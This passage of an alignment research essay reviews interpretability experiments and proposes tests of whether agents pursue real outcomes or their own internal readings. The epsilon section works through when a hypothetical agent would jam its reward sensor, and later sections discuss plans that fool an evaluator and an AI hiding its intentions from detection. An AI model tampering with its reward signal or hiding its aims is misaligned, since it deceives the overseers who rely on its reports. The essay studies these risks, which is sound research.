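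The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, where the unedited agent takes the short route. At every step, they added the probe's "never" weights to the activations for squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the direction that starts the long route, until the agent had taken it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels with two routes for the agent and 200 with two routes for a box, and compared the edits with equally large edits made using untrained, random probes.

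| Edited layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success of the random edits varied a lot between probes, but they worked surprisingly often, so some of the effect may come just from disturbing the short-route plan. The trained probes still did much better, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the plan.

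This result also fits both readings, because an agent would need a plan for pushing boxes whether it wanted the boxes on the targets or wanted to represent them as being there. The edit may even have replaced the agent's plan without changing its goal, since the edited agent took the long route although the short one is better under either goal.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports a related edit to the weights of a Sokoban network. The original network failed a 40 × 40 level because its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. After researchers adjusted the weights so that the plan spread further, the network solved the level. The edit improved the network's planning, which would help it whether its goal referred to the world or to its own internal representations.

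Editing a plan is harder in a language model. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B in a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. Activations near the end of a stretch of the model's reasoning predicted fairly well how settled its choice of move was. But when the researchers added a direction associated with a particular move to the activations, the model switched to that move only 3.6% of the time, the same rate as with a random direction. Replacing all the activations in a window of 12 tokens (short pieces of text) worked 20.8% of the time at the best layer.

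Adding a sentence to the model's reasoning that said its second choice of move was correct had a much bigger effect. The model always switched if, at that point, it gave a probability below 0.7 to the move it would otherwise have made, and it switched 62.5% of the time even when that probability was 0.95 or more. Editing a variable that a probe can read may therefore give an experimenter little control over the agent. Okcu and colleagues point out that the model might still use the information, since they tested only a few kinds of edit.

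Okcu and colleagues also estimated what the model values, by finding the scores for states of the grid that best explain its moves. After the model had reasoned, these scores predicted 45.2% of the moves in a test set, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even perfect predictions wouldn't have distinguished between the two readings, because the researchers calculated each state's score from the model's activations in that state. A high score near the goal could mean that the model values being there, or that it values the internal state it has there.

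### Trying to edit a goal

*Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to find and change the goals of an agent in Craftax, a game like a two-dimensional Minecraft. The agent has about 5 million weights and gets reward for a series of achievements that require gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. Linear probes on the agent's activations could predict which of several goals it seemed to be pursuing, but probes on the raw observation did equally well. Adding the activation probes' weights to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

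A better approach was to train the agent further with a new reward, such as one only for killing cows, and then copy the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying just 500 to 50,000 weights made the original agent as good at the new task as the retrained one.

This edit comes closer than the others to changing a goal. But the new reward came from real kills, so the agent might have come to want either dead cows or to register having killed them. It might also want neither. *Searching for Goals* favours the explanation that the copied weights strengthen immediate reactions, such as attacking a nearby cow, and don't involve long-term planning.

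### Whether the agent predicts its own beliefs

An agent can't plan for a credence that it doesn't predict, so experimenters who want to tell whether its goals refer to the world or to its own representations should first check whether it models its own later beliefs.

The Sokoban agent has part of a self-model, since the plan that Bush and colleagues decoded is a prediction of the agent's own moves. It is less clear whether such agents predict their own beliefs. On AXRP, Garriga-Alonso described a similar network that often paces around at the start of a level without pushing any boxes. When his team gave it extra processing time without making it move, it no longer paced over the next few steps. Training could have taught the network to pace on difficult levels because doing so led to more reward, so it may pace without predicting that it will have a better plan afterwards, or anything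 else about itself.

A researcher could use a probe to look for the agent's prediction of its own later credence. The probe would take the agent's activations at the fork and try to predict its credence, at the end of the walk, that it is at the cheese. In ordinary mazes, this could succeed without finding a self-model, because if the agent updates honestly, its present belief about the cheese already predicts its later credence well.

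The spread of the agent's possible later credences is more revealing. Suppose that at the fork, the agent gives 0.9 credence to the cheese being on the right. If the dead end is clear, its credence will go to 0 or 1 when it arrives, but if the dead end is full of fog, its credence will stay at 0.9. A researcher could train a probe to predict from the network's activity at the fork how sure the agent will be later. The probe might only detect fog, so the researcher should also test it on mazes where darkness or a broken camera hides the cheese. If it still works, the agent probably represents how sure it will be. The researcher could also tell the agent that a reset will return its credence to 0.5, and check whether its prediction of its later credence changes while its current belief about the cheese stays the same.

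Failing to find the prediction would be weak evidence that it doesn't exist. When Arghal and colleagues tried to recover the contents of 11 × 11 grids from GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe was 39.1% accurate and a small neural network was 75.7% accurate. Across their grids, accuracy also fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards, so a probe might miss a prediction that was easy to read earlier.

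An agent without such a prediction might still have habits that happen to raise its internal readings, as the rats may have had. But learning what a new switch does would give the agent no reason to flip it.

### Editing the two predictions separately

Suppose the agent predicts its own future beliefs in a maze that can have cheese in either branch, both or neither. For each branch, let W be the probability it gives to finding cheese at the end, and let B be the credence it expects to have, on arrival, that it is at the cheese. Before any edit, W and B are both 0.5 for the left branch and 0.1 for the right. The experimenter edits only the predictions for the right branch.

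| W for the right branch | B for the right branch | World-directed agent | Representation-directed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Left | Left |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Right | Right |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Right | Left |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Left | Right |

An ordinary belief edit usually raises both predictions, W and B. The agent predicts what it will believe (B) from what it expects to find (W), so if an experimenter raises W early in the network, later layers will raise B as well. To raise W alone, the experimenter has to let the later layers compute B and then set it back to 0.1 before the agent uses it to choose.

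This test can also detect mixed goals that the basic switch test misses. An agent that gives weight 0.8 to its later credence and 0.2 to the cheese would walk past the switch given a 0.9 chance of real cheese. If the experimenter raises only B, the agent scores the right branch at 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74 and the left at 0.5, so it goes right.

The most serious risk is mistaking a second copy of W for B. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that tracked the cheese, and signs of more. If an experimenter raised one of these copies instead of B, a world-directed agent might go right and look representation-directed. Before the test, the experimenter should check that announcing a reset changes B and not W.

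A world-directed agent could also treat B as evidence, because its beliefs are usually accurate. If it expects to believe that it is at the cheese, it may infer that the cheese will be there. The experimenter can prevent this by holding W at 0.1 after raising B. The choice should also be the agent's last, as in the test that erases its record.

None of the editing studies above changed an agent's prediction of its own beliefs. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) separately edited two related beliefs in a network that isn't an agent. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict sequences produced by two simple automata that respond to each other. The network tracked the hidden state of each automaton in a separate part of its activations.

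Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the network's belief about one automaton with the belief it would have had after a different sequence. The network's predictions then moved about 98% of the way from the old ones to those of an ideal reasoner with the new combination of beliefs. The method didn't work well for every pair of automata they tried.

The two beliefs were separate for a mathematical reason. If the automata's hidden states start out uncorrelated, an ideal observer who sees the whole exchange never needs to track correlations between them. But W and B nearly always match in ordinary mazes, so training puts little pressure on a network to store them separately. The agent may therefore need practice in mazes where it can foresee a mismatch, with rewards that favour neither kind of goal.

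Researchers can also build separate variables into a network. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict where simulated pedestrians were going. One channel holds the network's estimate of which of 24 places the pedestrian believes are open, and another holds its estimate of what the pedestrian prefers. All the places are actually open, so the first channel can represent a pedestrian's false belief that one is closed. When they marked a place as closed in this channel, the network became less likely to predict that the pedestrian would go there, though the effect was complex. The network predicts other agents and has no self-model, but researchers could try giving an agent a similar channel for its own later beliefs.

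### Measuring epsilon

Some agents also compute a value estimate, a number for how well a situation is likely to turn out. An experimenter could use it to measure Everitt and Hutter's ε, the most that corrupting the reward sensor can change the utility of a state. The experimenter would hold fixed what the agent represents about the task, vary what it represents about the sensor, and record how much the value estimate changes. The table shows invented results for two situations at the end of a walk.

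| What the agent represents about the task | Value if the sensor works | Value if the sensor is jammed at 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is at the cheese | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| It is not at the cheese | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

In this example, ε must be at least 0.18. Suppose the agent chooses actions using these values, and can either jam the sensor at the fork or walk somewhere with a chance p of finding cheese. Walking scores 0.92p + 0.03(1 − p), or 0.03 + 0.89p. Jamming scores 0.21, so the agent would jam its sensor whenever p was below about 0.20.

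Testing more states can reveal a higher ε but can't rule out a still higher one. This is a problem if the agent searches through many plans, because it may find a state the experimenter never tested.

A change in the value estimate also doesn't always reveal the agent's goal. Early in a walk, a broken sensor could lower the estimate just by making the cheese harder to find, which is why the example uses the end of the walk. A bigger problem is that designers usually train the value estimate to predict the reported reward, so an accurate estimate should rise when the sensor is jammed at 1. But in many agents, the value estimate is used only in training, and a separate output picks the moves. That output can favor different outcomes from the ones the value estimate rates highly, so the experimenter should also check whether the edit changes the agent's moves.

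Even a reliable measurement of ε would show only how much the agent cares about its reward sensor, not how much it cares about its own beliefs. To test for a representation-directed goal, the experimenter would also need to hold the cheese and the sensor fixed, vary the agent's prediction of its later credence, and measure how much the value changes.

### Agents that plan with learned models

Separating W from B is hardest in agents that predict the future in terms of their own internal codes, such as Dreamer and MuZero. Both learn a model of their environment that predicts latent states, which are lists of numbers standing for a situation. A latent state for the end of the right-hand corridor could be a prediction that there will be cheese there, or that the agent's encoder (the part that turns observations into codes) will produce the code for cheese. If the agent chooses actions by scoring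 predicted latent states, its goal might seem to be about its own codes.

Dreamer keeps a running summary of what has happened so far. When a new picture arrives, its encoder combines the picture with the summary to produce a code. A predictor estimates the code from the summary alone. Training reduces the difference between the estimate and the code, and also teaches Dreamer to reconstruct the picture and predict the reward from the summary and the code. Dreamer then learns which actions to take from imagined sequences that it generates with the predictor.

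MuZero also encodes its observations, and its model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Bush and colleagues describe MuZero as using this model to search through possible actions and pick those with the best predicted long-run consequences. Training runs the model through a series of actions MuZero actually took and compares its predictions with the rewards received, an estimate of the rewards still to come, and the moves favored by its search. The original design doesn't require the model to reconstruct the observation, or its predicted latent states to match those the encoder later produces.

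Predictions about the maze and predictions about the agent's encoding differ when the encoder will be wrong in a predictable way. Suppose a fault makes the encoder produce the code for cheese at a bare wall on the right, where the agent has often been. Dreamer's predictor will learn to predict the cheese code there, since that is what the encoder produces. This correctly predicts the agent's encoding, even though there is no cheese at the wall. MuZero's model learns to predict a state with no reward, because the agent never got a reward there. If the reward sensor at the wall were jammed at 1, both models would learn to predict a reward of 1, so neither is guaranteed to predict correctly whether the cheese is there.

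Dreamer would normally learn that the cheese code at this wall comes with no reward, and stop going there. An experimenter could prevent this by letting the predictor learn about the fault while freezing the parts that estimate reward and choose actions. If the agent then went to the wall, the interpretation would depend on whether some other part of it represents that there will be no cheese. If so, the agent foresees the mismatch and goes anyway, which suggests a representation-directed goal. If not, a single latent state is serving as both W and B, so the agent can't foresee the mismatch, and it is just as reasonable to say that the fault has misled it about the maze.

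In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) show how an experimenter could edit a predicted future. Their network models two colliding objects and has no goal. They first fed it an observation with one object's velocity changed, to see what internal state it would normally reach. They then tried to produce the same future by editing the original state. For changes to one component of an object's velocity, a single edit confined to four dimensions of the 192-dimensional state was enough to make the network predict the altered motion for 12 steps without further input.

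The edit's effect quickly spread to the rest of the network's state, so the four dimensions weren't a self-contained record of the motion. Edits to an object's position failed Liu and Chen's tests for whether an edit had only its intended effects. Maze experiments may have the same problem, because the location of the cheese is also a position.

### Choosing a plan because its score is wrong

Even a world-directed agent can choose a plan that has a high internal score but doesn't lead to cheese. Suppose an agent considers many plans, scores each by how likely it is to lead to cheese, and carries out the one with the highest score. Suppose also that one plan in a thousand leads to a yellow tarpaulin, which the agent's evaluator wrongly scores above any real cheese. If the agent considers 10 random plans, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them leads to the tarpaulin. With 1,000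 plans the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost certain.

In essays on this problem, Turner argues against designing agents to search for plans that an evaluator rates highly, because the search will also find inputs that fool the evaluator.

The agent that picks the tarpaulin doesn't need a self-model. It uses scores to compare its plans, but none of those plans aims at a high score. An agent that wants a high score predicts what its score will be and chooses plans on that basis. If the experimenter edits the first agent to represent the object as a tarpaulin, that agent should give up the plan. After the same edit, the second agent should keep going if it still expects a high score when it arrives.

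This test could fail if the evaluator gives a high score even to things the agent correctly represents as tarpaulins. The experimenter could then hold the agent's prediction about the object fixed and change only its prediction of its own later score. This change should make no difference to an agent whose evaluator is simply wrong about tarpaulins.

Varying how many plans the agent considers also helps. An agent that picks overrated plans by mistake should do so more often as it searches more, while an agent that wants a high reading should take an obvious switch even after a short search. Sokoban networks suit this test because researchers can give them extra computing time. Garriga-Alonso said on AXRP that extra time let his network solve 5% more levels overall, although it failed some that it had solved before. Those failures may have occurred because a longer search found plans that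 the network overrated, or because the extra time was unlike anything in its training.

### Networks that may have no separate goal

Most of these tests assume that the network predicts outcomes and scores them. Garriga-Alonso once hoped to detect planning by searching a network's activations for groups of numbers in which the highest determines what the agent does. Finding such scores would make the tests much easier, because the experimenter would know which numbers to watch. He has become less confident that this search would catch an AI that hides its intentions, since such an AI might react to its situation without comparing futures in detail.

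He also described a maze-solving network that doesn't seem to score outcomes. It treats any square with walls on three sides as another wall, and repeats this until only the path to the goal is left. An experimenter could change the network's route by editing its map of the maze. But if the network only fills in dead ends, it has no prediction about its own beliefs to edit and no value to measure.

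Other agents seem to respond to several things at once. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in the grid, GPT-OSS-20B still nearly always reached the goal, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of the moves that weren't on a shortest path, 75% went towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, an experiment on the model's predictions about the goal square could miss part of what influences its behavior.

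Garriga-Alonso similarly expects that trained networks often combine a main goal with simpler tendencies, such as going right. An experimenter might find that an agent's pursuit of cheese is directed at the world, while its habit of going right serves no goal. Editing W and B can show which predictions affect the agent's choices, but if the agent has no B and doesn't score outcomes, there may be no fact about which of the two goals it has.
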